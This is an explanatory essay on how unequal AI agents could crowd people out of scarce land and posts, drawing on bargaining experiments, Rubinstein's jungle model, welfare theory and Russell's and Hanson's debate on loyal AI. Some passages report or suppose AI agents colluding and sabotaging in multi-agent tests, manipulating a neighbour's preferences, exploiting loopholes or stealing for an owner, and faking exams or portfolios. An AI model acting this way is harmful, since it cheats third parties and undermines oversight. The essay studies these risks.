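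Imas also reports an experiment with Graelin Mandel on art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but an AI-generated one by only 21%, apparently because buyers felt an AI could always produce another. In the interview with Patel, however, Imas said having one copy or 500 made no difference for AI-made prints, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Imas expects people to spend more on goods and services that involve other people as AI makes ordinary products cheap. This could create jobs, but human attention is also in limited supply. If the best piano teacher has 30 hours a week and Ada books 25 of them, the district's other children have to share the remaining five.

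Economists' usual results become less reliable when people care about what others have. In an example from Richter and Rubinstein, three people live in three houses arranged in a circle, and the two strongest each want to live directly clockwise of the other. In any arrangement, one of those two can get the position they want by forcing the weakest person to swap houses, so no arrangement is stable.

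One way for more people to come first is to have more contests. Ben may not mind having the smallest farm if he also has the best bees. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that some positional competitions are worse than others, and models how suppliers respond when positional goods become expensive. New clubs, prizes and neighbourhoods could reduce some of the competition for the old ones. But Ada's AI can enter her in the new contests too, and Ben would still need somewhere to live even if he won a new beekeeping prize.

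### When the neighbours buy AI as well

Ben and Cal may be able to keep their places by getting AI help too. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal all apply for one post worth 90. Without AI, each has a one-in-three chance, worth 30 on average. AI help costs 5 and makes an application count double. If only Ada buys it, her application counts for two out of a total of four, so her chance rises to one half. After paying for the help, she gets 45 − 5 = 40 on average.

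| Who buys AI help | Ada | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ada | 40 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Ada and Ben | 31 | 31 | 18 |
| All three | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each of them does better by buying, whatever the other two do, so all three buy. Their chances go back to one in three, and each is 5 worse off than if nobody had bought. AI help has prevented the crowding out, but 15 of the 90 has gone to the company that sells it.

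The waste is greatest when AI help is expensive but each person would still be worse off without it. At a price just under 12, all three buy it and together spend nearly 36 to stay where they were. If it were free, all three would use it and lose nothing, and if it cost more than 15, nobody would buy it.

Hirsch described a similar process before AI. As Tyssedal explains, when more people compete for leadership jobs, employers screen harder and applicants spend longer in education, so everyone puts in more effort for the same number of jobs. If AI makes applications easy to polish, employers will probably add interviews and trial periods, which take time that AI cannot save the applicant.

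An agreement to stop buying would help all three people in the table, but it could hurt Ada if she had a better AI. Suppose hers makes an application count four times and theirs only twice, at the same price of 5. If everyone buys, she is left with 40 and they have 17.5 each, so she would refuse a truce that gave her 30. *Cardinal Sins?*, a paper on conspicuous consumption, reaches a related conclusion for people who care about how far ahead of others they are as well as their rank. In that case, competition for status mostly makes people consume too much, but moving to what is best for society can leave the rich worse off.

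Kashdan and Klein doubt that such races are a serious problem. They object that Frank's case for widespread market failure rests on shaky assumptions, including that winner-take-all markets are common and that people don't find their own ways to limit the damage. The example also assumes that AI help affects only who gets the post. If Ada's AI teaches her to do the job well, her employer gains something from the 5 she spent.

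### When a claim needs a reason

An employer might also refuse to give the post to whoever pushes hardest. *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle* (Rubinstein and Yıldız, 2021) adds this kind of restraint to the house example. In its model, society accepts certain criteria for ranking people, such as wealth, intelligence or education. A person can justify a claim to a place if they rank clearly first, by at least one criterion, among everyone who prefers that place to their own. In a "civilized equilibrium", whoever holds a place can justify having it and is stronger than any rival who can also justify a claim.

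Suppose there is a senior, a middle and a junior post, and everyone prefers them in that order. Thanks to her AI, Ada is the strongest, followed by Ben and then Cal. Cal has the most experience, followed by Ben and then Ada. In an exam, Ben came first, Cal second and Ada last.

If only experience counts, Cal gets the senior post, Ben the middle one and Ada the junior one. Ada's strength doesn't help her. If the exam counts too, Ben and Cal can both justify a claim to the senior post, and Ben gets it because he is stronger. Cal gets the middle post because he beats Ada on both criteria, and Ada still gets the junior one.

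Now suppose her AI coaches her to first place in the exam, ahead of Ben and Cal. She still has the least experience, but one good reason is enough to justify a claim to the senior post. Cal, who has the most experience, can justify a claim too, but she is stronger, so she gets the post. Ben gets the middle post and Cal gets the junior one, which is the same allocation as under the law of the jungle.

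So a single criterion restrains the strongest person completely, and each additional one gives her another chance to justify what she takes. Rubinstein and Yıldız show that the jungle outcome survives in a civilized society if, for each person, some accepted criterion ranks them above everyone weaker. This condition holds if strength itself is an accepted criterion, because the strong can then always justify what they take. It also holds if people can justify a claim simply by being who they are, because then everyone has a reason and only strength can decide between them.

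A land auction sells to the highest bidder. This limits the use of force, since Ben can't take a field that Cal has paid for, but it gives Ada first choice as soon as she is the richest. Whether rules protect her neighbours depends on whether the AI can supply what the rules require. It can easily supply money but not twenty years of residence in the district, though it might persuade the council to drop that requirement.

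An AI that coaches Ada for an exam leaves her knowing more, but it could also sit a remote exam for her or write her portfolio. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh argued that AI weakens many of the signals economists rely on, such as credentials as a sign of skill and output as a sign of effort. Rules based on such signals may restrain Ada less than they seem to, since her AI can produce them even if she lacks the skill.

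Ben and Cal could respond by getting AI-written portfolios too. Some of the criteria that Rubinstein and Yıldız consider are properties that a person either has or lacks, and such a property justifies a claim only if no rival has it. Once all three have an impressive portfolio, it no longer justifies anyone's claim, and the decision depends on the remaining criteria. Unlike the race for the post, this could help the person with the most experience.

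Rules can also block changes that would help some people and hurt nobody. In one of Rubinstein and Yıldız's examples with four people, two would each prefer the other's place, and swapping would affect nobody else. They can't swap because the strongest person, who would gain from the swap, can't justify a claim to the place she wants. One rival for that place beats her by one accepted criterion, and a different rival beats her by the other. Such waste never occurs under a single strict criterion, but with several criteria there may be no stable arrangement at all.

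The model also lets people use any accepted criterion for any place. Rubinstein and Yıldız think this is sensible for similar things, such as offices or lecture times, but not for a hierarchy of jobs, where an employer could accept leadership skills as a reason for a senior post but not for a junior one. The model also assumes that the strong obey the rules. An employer can enforce them by refusing to hire Ada, and a land registry can refuse to record a sale, so both have some power over her unless her AI can replace or bypass them.

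## What experiments with unequal AI agents show

How much Ada's neighbours would lose in a land market depends on how large an advantage her AI gives her, which only experiments can measure. Researchers have begun such experiments, in which AI agents of unequal ability bargain with each other. In the main trials, agents cannot take anything by force, so they can get ahead only by making better deals.

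### An office market run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the company, which develops the Claude models, let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system, and the employees couldn't intervene.

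Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once with the same people. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

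| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the effects on prices and on the number of deals are statistically significant, and the other two are not.

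The average price was about $20, so the price effects amount to 12 or 13%. Some individual differences were much larger. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities, because which deals took place wasn't random. But the owner benefits just as much when an agent finds a keener buyer as when it haggles well.

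The effect on the number of deals may matter more than the effect on prices. In the real market, the average person made about 5.4 deals. Better prices on that many deals would be worth around $14, whereas two extra deals could mean getting two things that someone else wanted.

But the experiment doesn't show whether Opus users took deals from Haiku users, because there was no market in which everyone used Haiku to compare against. Without Opus, the extra deals might have gone to Haiku users, or they might not have happened at all.

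People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at an average of 4.06, against 4.05 for deals by Opus agents, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher.

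With only 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred the same model, so a moderate preference for Opus could easily have gone undetected. The rankings also covered everything a person had bought and sold, and someone who got a book they loved might reasonably not care that they paid $2 too much for it. Even so, the result suggests that Ben might not complain about a weak agent, because each of its deals could look fair to him.

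### The model and the person instructing it

Project Deal also tested whether people got better prices by telling their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did so got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less either.

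Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) gave everyone the same model, let people write their own instructions, and reached a somewhat different conclusion. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that the results varied more than when humans negotiated directly. This may be surprising, since identical models could have made everyone bargain alike. According to Anthropic, Imas and colleagues found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

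The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. In Project Deal, everyone's instructions came from an interview with Claude, which may have evened out differences in how well people explain what they want. Imas and colleagues left those differences in. If their finding holds more widely, giving Ben the same model as Ada wouldn't put them on equal terms, because she might be better at using it.

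In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices had AI agents trade books for them. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A better negotiator would therefore be of limited use to Ada if it didn't know which field she wanted.

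### Cars, electronics and houses

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested agents on more expensive goods. The agents bargained over real cars, electronic devices and houses, but nothing was sold. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated. The buyer's agent had a budget.

To measure the cost of having a weak agent, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the strong agent. The weak ones were OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models from Alibaba. The comparison covers the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under all seven pairings:

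| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% less |
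| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |

Weak buyers lost only 1 or 2%, much less than in Project Deal. One likely reason is that both sides knew the retail price. When even a strong buyer gets only 6% off, a weak one who pays the full price doesn't lose much. There is no such reference price for second-hand bikes or in most fields.

The percentages understate the sellers' losses because they measure what the buyer paid, not the sellers' profit. If a seller's costs are 80 and the price drops from 100 to 86, revenue falls by 14% but profit falls by 70%. The percentages also mostly reflect the houses, because the average payment was about $1.4 million.

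Comparing only completed deals leaves out some of the harm a weak agent can do. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price, often after the seller's agent asked about the budget and based its offer on the answer. Ada could therefore pay more if her agent revealed her wealth.

### Agents measured against a theoretical equilibrium

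Both experiments measured agents only against other agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) also calculates what perfectly rational negotiators would do. A seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

The theoretical standard is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs based on what the other side does. For example, the seller might infer from a small order that demand is low. Rational negotiators would agree after 1.25 rounds on average. Across nine models, the agents took 2.98 rounds, but they reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint profit.

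The full study includes 9,840 negotiations. In some of them, Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Buyer's share of the profit | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 62.1% |

Unlike Project Deal, this experiment shows what happens to someone with a weak agent when only the other side upgrades. Ben's share falls from 58.1% to 47.7% if he is the seller, and from 41.9% to 35.2% if he is the buyer. Mixing the models made no statistically significant difference to the two sides' combined share of the possible profit, so the better agent gained mainly at the other side's expense. But Ben still gets a substantial share, so the outcome is very different from the jungle.

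In Liang and Xu's experiments, patience mattered more than the choice between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. They told each agent how quickly a deal would lose value for each side as rounds passed. Buyers got about 67% of the profit when delay hurt the seller much more, and about 26% when it hurt the buyer much more. Outside the lab, patience often depends on money. If Ada can wait a year for the right price and Ben has a debt due on Friday, an equally good agent may not help Ben much.

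The agents also divided the profit more evenly than theory predicts. In the condition least favourable to buyers, they would get about 13% in equilibrium, but they got 40% across all nine models. In the most favourable condition, they would get about 91%, but they got only 71%. It is unclear why. If this tendency comes from how developers currently train their models, Ben shouldn't rely on it, because a developer could train an agent to bargain harder.

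Liang and Xu found that a more capable model doesn't always beat a less capable one from another company. When the leading models from three companies faced each other, Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was also highly capable but got only 27% as a seller. Project Deal couldn't have revealed such differences because all its agents came from one company. Ada might pay for the AI with the best test scores and still lose to a neighbour whose AI negotiates better.

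The weakest models sometimes accepted terms that lost money for the person they represented, although their instructions forbade it. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% of those between mid-tier models, and none between the leading models. Most of these mistakes came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. If cheap models keep improving, Ben's model may soon stop making such mistakes, even if Ada's remains more capable.

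### Unequal access, and help for people who have none

Having a worse agent is only one way to be at a disadvantage. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, a paper first published in 2025, distinguish three kinds of inequality:

- **Availability:** whether someone can get an agent at all, and whether they can afford it and know how to use it.
- **Quality:** how intelligent, fast and reliable the agent is, how it tends to behave, and which outside systems it can use.
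- **Quantity:** how many agents someone can run at once.

The bargaining experiments mainly test the effect of agent quality, since everyone in them has one agent. In a real land market, Cal might have no agent while Ada has a thousand searching for owners who need to sell quickly. But Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding very similar agents brought sharply diminishing returns because their work overlapped.

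They argue that this inequality differs from earlier gaps in access to technology for two reasons. Someone with many agents is more like the head of a large workforce than the owner of a better tool. The agents may also compete directly with other people's agents. Ada's buying a better plough doesn't reduce the yield of Ben's field, but if her agent outbargains his, he gets a worse deal.

People already have very unequal access to help. Ada may have a lawyer and a broker while Ben does his own paperwork. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could offer ordinary users help that is now mainly available to the wealthy, such as negotiating terms or challenging unfair charges. Suppose Ada's advisers improve her terms by 30 a year, while Ben has no advisers and gets no such benefit. If AI raises her benefit to 40 and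 gives him 30, the gap shrinks from 30 to 10, even though she still has the better agent.

None of these trials tests that possibility directly, because none compares a person who has a cheap agent with the same person bargaining alone. Sharp and colleagues mention workplace studies in which AI tools helped less experienced staff the most, but they doubt this would continue once agents can manage whole tasks with little human input. A smaller gap also helps Ben less when he and Ada want the same field, because he may understand the contract better than before and still be outbid.

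Companies that run online markets could decide who benefits. Pattison and colleagues point out that websites can block agents through technical barriers and terms of service, often in secret. A legal standard emerging from Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity would require an agent to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. If the site that auctions land admits only a few approved agents, the quality of Ben's agent may not matter. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also warns that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and considers designing auctions to allocate resources fairly.

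### What carries over to Ada

In each of the three main experiments, which used different goods and models, a more capable model usually got better terms than a weaker one from the same company. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern among six Qwen models of increasing size. This gives modest support to premise 1, since an AI that repeatedly gets better terms makes its principal richer. The exact percentages are less useful for a forecast, because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The experiments also don't show how long anyone could stay ahead.

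The experiments can't show what would happen if only one person had a highly capable agent. In Project Deal's mixed markets, about half the agents used Opus, so the Opus agents competed with each other as well as with the Haiku agents. A single Opus agent might have done much better. In the other two experiments, each negotiation had only two sides, so neither side could turn to someone else, and the buyer couldn't lose the item to another buyer.

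Participants in Project Deal also had more than 500 listed items to choose from, so someone who lost a snowboard to a better agent could look for something else to buy. That would be much harder for someone who lost the last field in the district.

The agents also could not seize anything, because nobody could collect an item without a deal. Good behaviour under such rules is weak evidence of how agents would behave without them. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), experiments on groups of Claude agents produced collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate.

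Finally, the trials were too short for advantages to accumulate. Everyone in Project Deal started with the same budget, and the market closed after a week. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal start with equal wealth and reinvest everything they earn. Ben and Cal earn 10% a year, while Ada's better agent earns her 12%. After 50 years she has almost two and a half times as much money as either of them. If they divide the 90 hectares in proportion to their wealth, she gets about 50 and they get about 20 each. But her advantage might also disappear within a year or grow as she gets richer, and a one-week market can't show which would happen.

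### An experiment that could test crowding out

A better experiment could put people in groups of ten and give each person nine plots of simulated land. Each plot would pay its owner real money in each of 20 rounds. Agents would trade the plots, and earnings would carry over to the next round.

Some groups would have only weak agents, some would have one strong agent, and some only strong ones. The main comparison would be between the nine people facing a single strong agent and the people in the all-weak groups. Since the supply of plots is fixed, the average holding in an all-weak group has to be nine plots, but those groups are still needed to measure how much money people make and how many lose all their land even when nobody has a better agent.

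The researchers could test seizure by letting agents in half the groups try to take each other's plots. An attack would cost money, and its success would depend on a contest between the two agents, such as finding a flaw in the software of a simulated lock. Owners could pool their money to defend themselves or punish an attacker. This would show whether a strong agent can defeat its neighbours one at a time before they unite.

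Other variations could test the rest of the argument. To test premise 2, the researchers could pay some people for every plot they held and others only for their first 20. This would also show whether agents hoard land that is useless to their owners. In some groups, the researchers could give everyone else the strong model after ten rounds, to see whether those people could win back what they had lost. Before telling people which agent they had, the researchers could also ask them whether they thought they had been treated fairly.

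Such an experiment would have to be large, because people in the same group affect each other's results, so each group counts as a single observation. If the number of plots one person ends up with typically varies by ten between groups, researchers would need about 63 groups, or 630 people, for each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five plots. Rerunning the markets with the same people's stated preferences, as in Project Swap, would take less effort, but it would show only how much the agents' behaviour varies, not how much people vary.

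Premise 3 depends partly on what people are willing to do to each other, so each owner would decide before the first round whether their agent may seize land. Owners would know how strong their agent was and that any plot it took would reduce another participant's real earnings.

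## How the outcome is judged and how it could be shared differently

An experiment could measure how much land Ada's neighbours lose, but people might still disagree about whether the loss is acceptable. Economists usually start with Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Ada holding all 90 hectares meets that standard if she has some use for every hectare, because giving Ben a field would then make her worse off.

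If all three could use all the land, an equal split would be just as efficient, so efficiency is no reason to prefer either division.

To choose between them, economists use social welfare functions, which give each outcome a score based on how well off everyone is. Korinek and Balwit describe several. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. A Rawlsian function, after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off person. Here are the scores of four efficient divisions, with utility equal either to a person's hectares or to their square root:

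| Hectares: Ada, Ben, Cal | Sum of hectares | Sum of square roots | Hectares of the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 16.4 | 30 |
| 50, 20, 20 | 90 | 16.0 | 20 |
| 60, 30, 0 | 90 | 13.2 | 0 |
| 90, 0, 0 | 90 | 9.5 | 0 |

The sum of hectares is the same in every row because it ignores how the land is distributed. The Rawlsian score is the same in the last two rows, although Ben has a farm in one and nothing in the other. Choosing a function therefore means deciding how much inequality matters and whose inequality counts.

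How Ada got her advantage may matter too. In his closing comments on the jungle model, Rubinstein writes that we might accept a market's outcome if people's initial holdings reflect values we want to promote, but not if someone allocated the initial wealth unfairly, dishonestly or arbitrarily. He takes a similar view of power. By that reasoning, someone might accept Ada's large farm if she spent years building the AI but object to it if she inherited the AI from an uncle, even though the scores in the table would be the same.

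### Redistributing money and redistributing strength

If the district agrees on a division, it can in theory achieve it in a market by redistributing money. Under the second welfare theorem, as stated in *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), any Pareto-efficient allocation can be a market equilibrium after some redistribution of what people start with. The theorem requires a continuity condition and "convex" preferences and production. Convexity roughly means that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes and that large-scale production has no special advantage.

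The transfers have to be lump sums, meaning fixed amounts that don't depend on what anyone does afterwards. Take the earlier rental market, in which Ada earns 1,000, Ben and Cal earn 100 each, and everyone spends 30% of their income on land:

| Ada pays in total | Incomes: Ada, Ben, Cal | Hectares: Ada, Ben, Cal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000, 100, 100 | 75, 7.5, 7.5 |
| 300 | 700, 250, 250 | 52.5, 18.75, 18.75 |
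| 600 | 400, 400, 400 | 30, 30, 30 |

Once people have the money, the market allocates the fields, so nobody has to decide who gets which one. Ada has no reason to let her AI earn less, because she owes the same amount whatever it earns. Real governments mostly tax what people earn, spend or own, and under those taxes Ada could reduce her bill by earning less or hiding some of her income.

In the jungle, Ada would take the money back. The jungle's counterpart to a transfer is a change in the order of strength, which is a much cruder tool. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the second welfare theorem can't hold in the jungle in general, because reordering can produce only a few of the efficient divisions. Piccione considers making power more flexible by limiting how much each person can seize, but he expects that to undermine efficiency.

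Houses are an exception. For any efficient assignment of one house per person, we can rank the owner of each house above everyone who would prefer that house to their own. This ranking can't run in a circle, because everyone in the circle could then move into the house they preferred, and the assignment wouldn't be efficient. So every efficient assignment results from some order of strength. But if Ada, Ben and Cal all agree on which house is worst, one of them gets it whatever the order. In a market, the other two could compensate that person.

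Perrier doubts that prices and transfers would be enough in an economy with superintelligent agents, and derives conditions that the standard argument for the theorem would need. One concerns rights that money can't replace. If Ben wouldn't accept any sum for his vote on the district council, no transfer can make up for losing it. Another is that nobody manipulates what people want after they receive the money and before they spend it. Suppose the district gives Ben 300 so he can rent more land, but Ada's AI then persuades him that farming has no future. He still has the money, but the land goes to Ada. The authorities must also be able to tell whether the result is the one they intended. Perrier doesn't rule out other ways of reaching the same allocation.

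### What it would mean to serve society

Ada's AI could also serve other people directly, so that nobody had to correct its effects later. Korinek and Balwit call this social alignment. In their ideal version, they assume that society has a complete ranking of all the choices the AI could face, and that society itself creates, operates and fully controls the AI. Social alignment is then direct alignment with society as the operator.

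A perfectly altruistic operator would do equally well in theory. But Korinek and Balwit warn that she becomes a dictator if she is wrong about what society prefers or if its preferences change. They consider this a significant risk where no democratic process can correct her.

Society also rarely has a complete ranking. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal vote on three ways to divide the land, and each wants as much as possible:

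| Plan | Ada | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 50 |

Ben and Cal prefer Y to X, Ada and Cal prefer Z to Y, and Ada and Ben prefer X to Z. Whichever plan the AI carries out, a majority would prefer another one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that every method of combining individual rankings has problems of this kind unless one person dictates the result.

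For practical purposes, Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a partial ordering, which contains only the comparisons that people generally agree on. An AI is socially aligned if its choices never contradict these comparisons. Rights are a common way to record such agreements, since they protect certain things and leave the rest open. Larger groups usually agree on less, so a village could give its AIs more guidance than a nation could.

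Almost everyone in the district would agree that Ada's AI mustn't drive Ben off his farm by force, but they might disagree about whether it may outbid him. Korinek and Balwit count losses caused by price changes as effects on others, which they call pecuniary externalities. Ben's higher rent is one. But they also say that a company's AI can be socially aligned when it takes customers from a rival, because society accepts that kind of competition. If society also accepts people outbidding each other for land, an AI that leaves Ben and Cal with 7.5 hectares each is socially aligned too.

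Total exclusion might be different, since Korinek and Balwit suggest that people nearly everywhere would object to a superhuman AI that displaced all human labour if nobody ensured that people had enough to survive on. An AI that respected that objection couldn't leave Ben and Cal without land or any other means of support, but it could leave them with much less than they had.

### Russell's objection to a loyal AI

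The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, proposes that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain about what those are, so that they keep learning from what people do. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* compares this with an employer's problem of motivating an employee, though the machine, unlike the employee, has no interests of its own. If Russell's approach worked for a single owner, it would make premise 4 true, and Ada's AI would faithfully serve her with whatever it won.

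Russell objects to an AI that attends only to its owner's preferences in his book *Human Compatible*, which Robin Hanson quotes at length in a review called *Russell's Human Compatible*. If the owner doesn't care about other people, the AI might steal for her. He argues that making her strictly liable, so that she pays for any harm whether or not she was at fault, would only teach the AI not to get caught. Even an AI that committed no crimes would find countless legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense. Russell thinks people seldom exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they aren't clever enough to find them.

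Suppose an old by-law lets anyone claim a field whose owner has missed a registration deadline. Few farmers would check for missed deadlines, and fewer would use one against a neighbour. Ada's AI could check every field in the district every morning. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of Russell's book, gives the example of an AI exploiting loopholes to get its owner the horn of an endangered rhino. According to the summary, Russell's answer is an AI that pursues a weighted combination of everybody's preferences.

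### Adding up what everyone wants

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the design of such an AI into three decisions: whose views count, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. If only landowners count, the AI ignores Cal when he is a tenant. If future residents count as well, it may have to set fields aside for people who haven't been born.

It is difficult to compare how much different people want things because there is no common unit. Suppose each person's satisfaction is the logarithm of their land, and the AI maximises the sum. It gives each person 30 hectares. If the AI estimates that Ada feels everything ten times as strongly as the others, it gives her 75 hectares and them 7.5 each, the same split the market produced when she was ten times as rich. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster" is the extreme case, someone who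 gets so much satisfaction from resources that maximising total utility means giving them nearly everything.

Ada and her neighbours would also have a reason to exaggerate their needs. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) extends Russell's approach to a robot that learns from several people, and finds that each person's best way to behave towards the robot depends on how the others behave. If Ben expects Ada to overstate her needs, he may have to overstate his own to keep his share. Ada would have an advantage here too if she had her own AI that was good at persuasion.

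There is a strong argument for using a weighted sum despite these problems. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the idea that an AI should do what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. If each person and the AI maximise expected utility, and the AI always prefers an option that everyone prefers, then the AI has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because any other rule could lead it to a choice that is worse for everybody.

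For example, suppose an AI is dividing 40 hectares between Ben and Cal, whose utility is the number of hectares they get. It can toss a coin and give one of them all 40, or it can give each of them 15 and lose 10 to a boundary road. Both men prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them 20 hectares on average. An AI that maximises the expected holding of whoever ends up with less chooses the equal split, whereas one that maximises the sum of their utilities tosses the coin and leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who objects to leaving one man with nothing has a reason to reject the theorem's assumptions.

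The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Giving Ada a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0 is as consistent with its assumptions as giving everyone equal weight, so an AI loyal only to Ada also maximises a weighted sum.

Fixed weights also require people to have the same beliefs about the future. Russell's slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, cite his work with Critch and Desai showing that when beliefs differ, the weights shift towards whoever's predictions turn out to be correct. Suppose Ada and Ben share 60 hectares through one AI, start with equal weights, and again have logarithmic utility. Ada thinks the probability of a wet year is 80%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. Both will agree that Ada should get 48 hectares in a wet year and Ben 48 in a dry one, because each expects the year that favours them. If the year is wet, Ada's weight becomes four times Ben's. After three wet years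 it is 64 times his, and he has less than one hectare. If Ada also has her own AI that gives her better forecasts than Ben's, the shared AI could leave him with almost no land under an arrangement he agreed to in advance.

Envy and spite raise another difficulty. Suppose Ada gets 12 units of satisfaction from keeping a lakeside plot empty so that her view is exclusive, and Ben would get 10 from living there. An AI that maximised total satisfaction would leave the plot empty. Russell's slides suggest giving zero weight to preferences such as sadism, pride and envy, which would let Ben have the plot. But it may be hard to tell which preferences those are. If Ben resents Ada's 75 hectares, he might be envious, or he might think the division is unfair. An AI that ignored every preference about what others have would also ignore his sense of fairness.

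In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies to the worry that a single AI would impose one set of values on everyone. He argues that when a choice affects only one group, an AI that maximises the sum of utilities follows that group's values. When a choice affects groups with conflicting preferences, someone has to make trade-offs, whether that is an AI or the United Nations. Few of the AI's decisions about scarce land would affect only one person.

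### The case for loyalty

Russell himself worries that nobody would buy an AI that cares equally about everyone. In the passages Hanson quotes, Russell suggests that the AI should have some loyalty to its owner, perhaps depending on what she paid, and that society could compensate her when the AI helps others.

Hanson objects that giving the owner any extra weight brings back the original problem. If the AI counts Ada's gains double, it will take something worth 10 to Ben whenever she would gain more than 5. A commenter on the review suggested that making someone worse off than they are now should count for more than failing to help them. This would protect the 30 hectares Ben already has. It would do less for Cal if he has always been a tenant and hopes to buy a field.

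Hanson defends loyal AI on different grounds. He thinks Russell imagines a world in which only one person has an advanced robot. If most people had one, Hanson argues, the other robots would watch for violations and work together to discourage them. He sees no reason why smart robot servants would then cause more cheating than smart human ones. This defence doesn't apply to Ada while she is far ahead of everyone else, but it suggests that the trouble comes from her lead rather than the AI's loyalty.

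People also value making their own choices. Korinek and Balwit call the freedom to decide for oneself, where society has no agreed preference, an important value in open societies. For example, Ben may spend his savings on a rose garden even if Cal needs the money more. If Ben's AI weighed everyone's interests equally, it might buy Cal a plough instead. Ben would then lose control of his savings even without a dominant neighbour.

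Ben would also have less reason to trust the AI. A client tells her lawyer things that could hurt her case because she expects the lawyer to stay on her side. If Ben's AI might use what it knew about his debts to get Ada a better price, he would tell it less, and it would be less able to help him. As the weaker party, Ben may need a loyal agent more than Ada does, since he has few other advantages when they negotiate.

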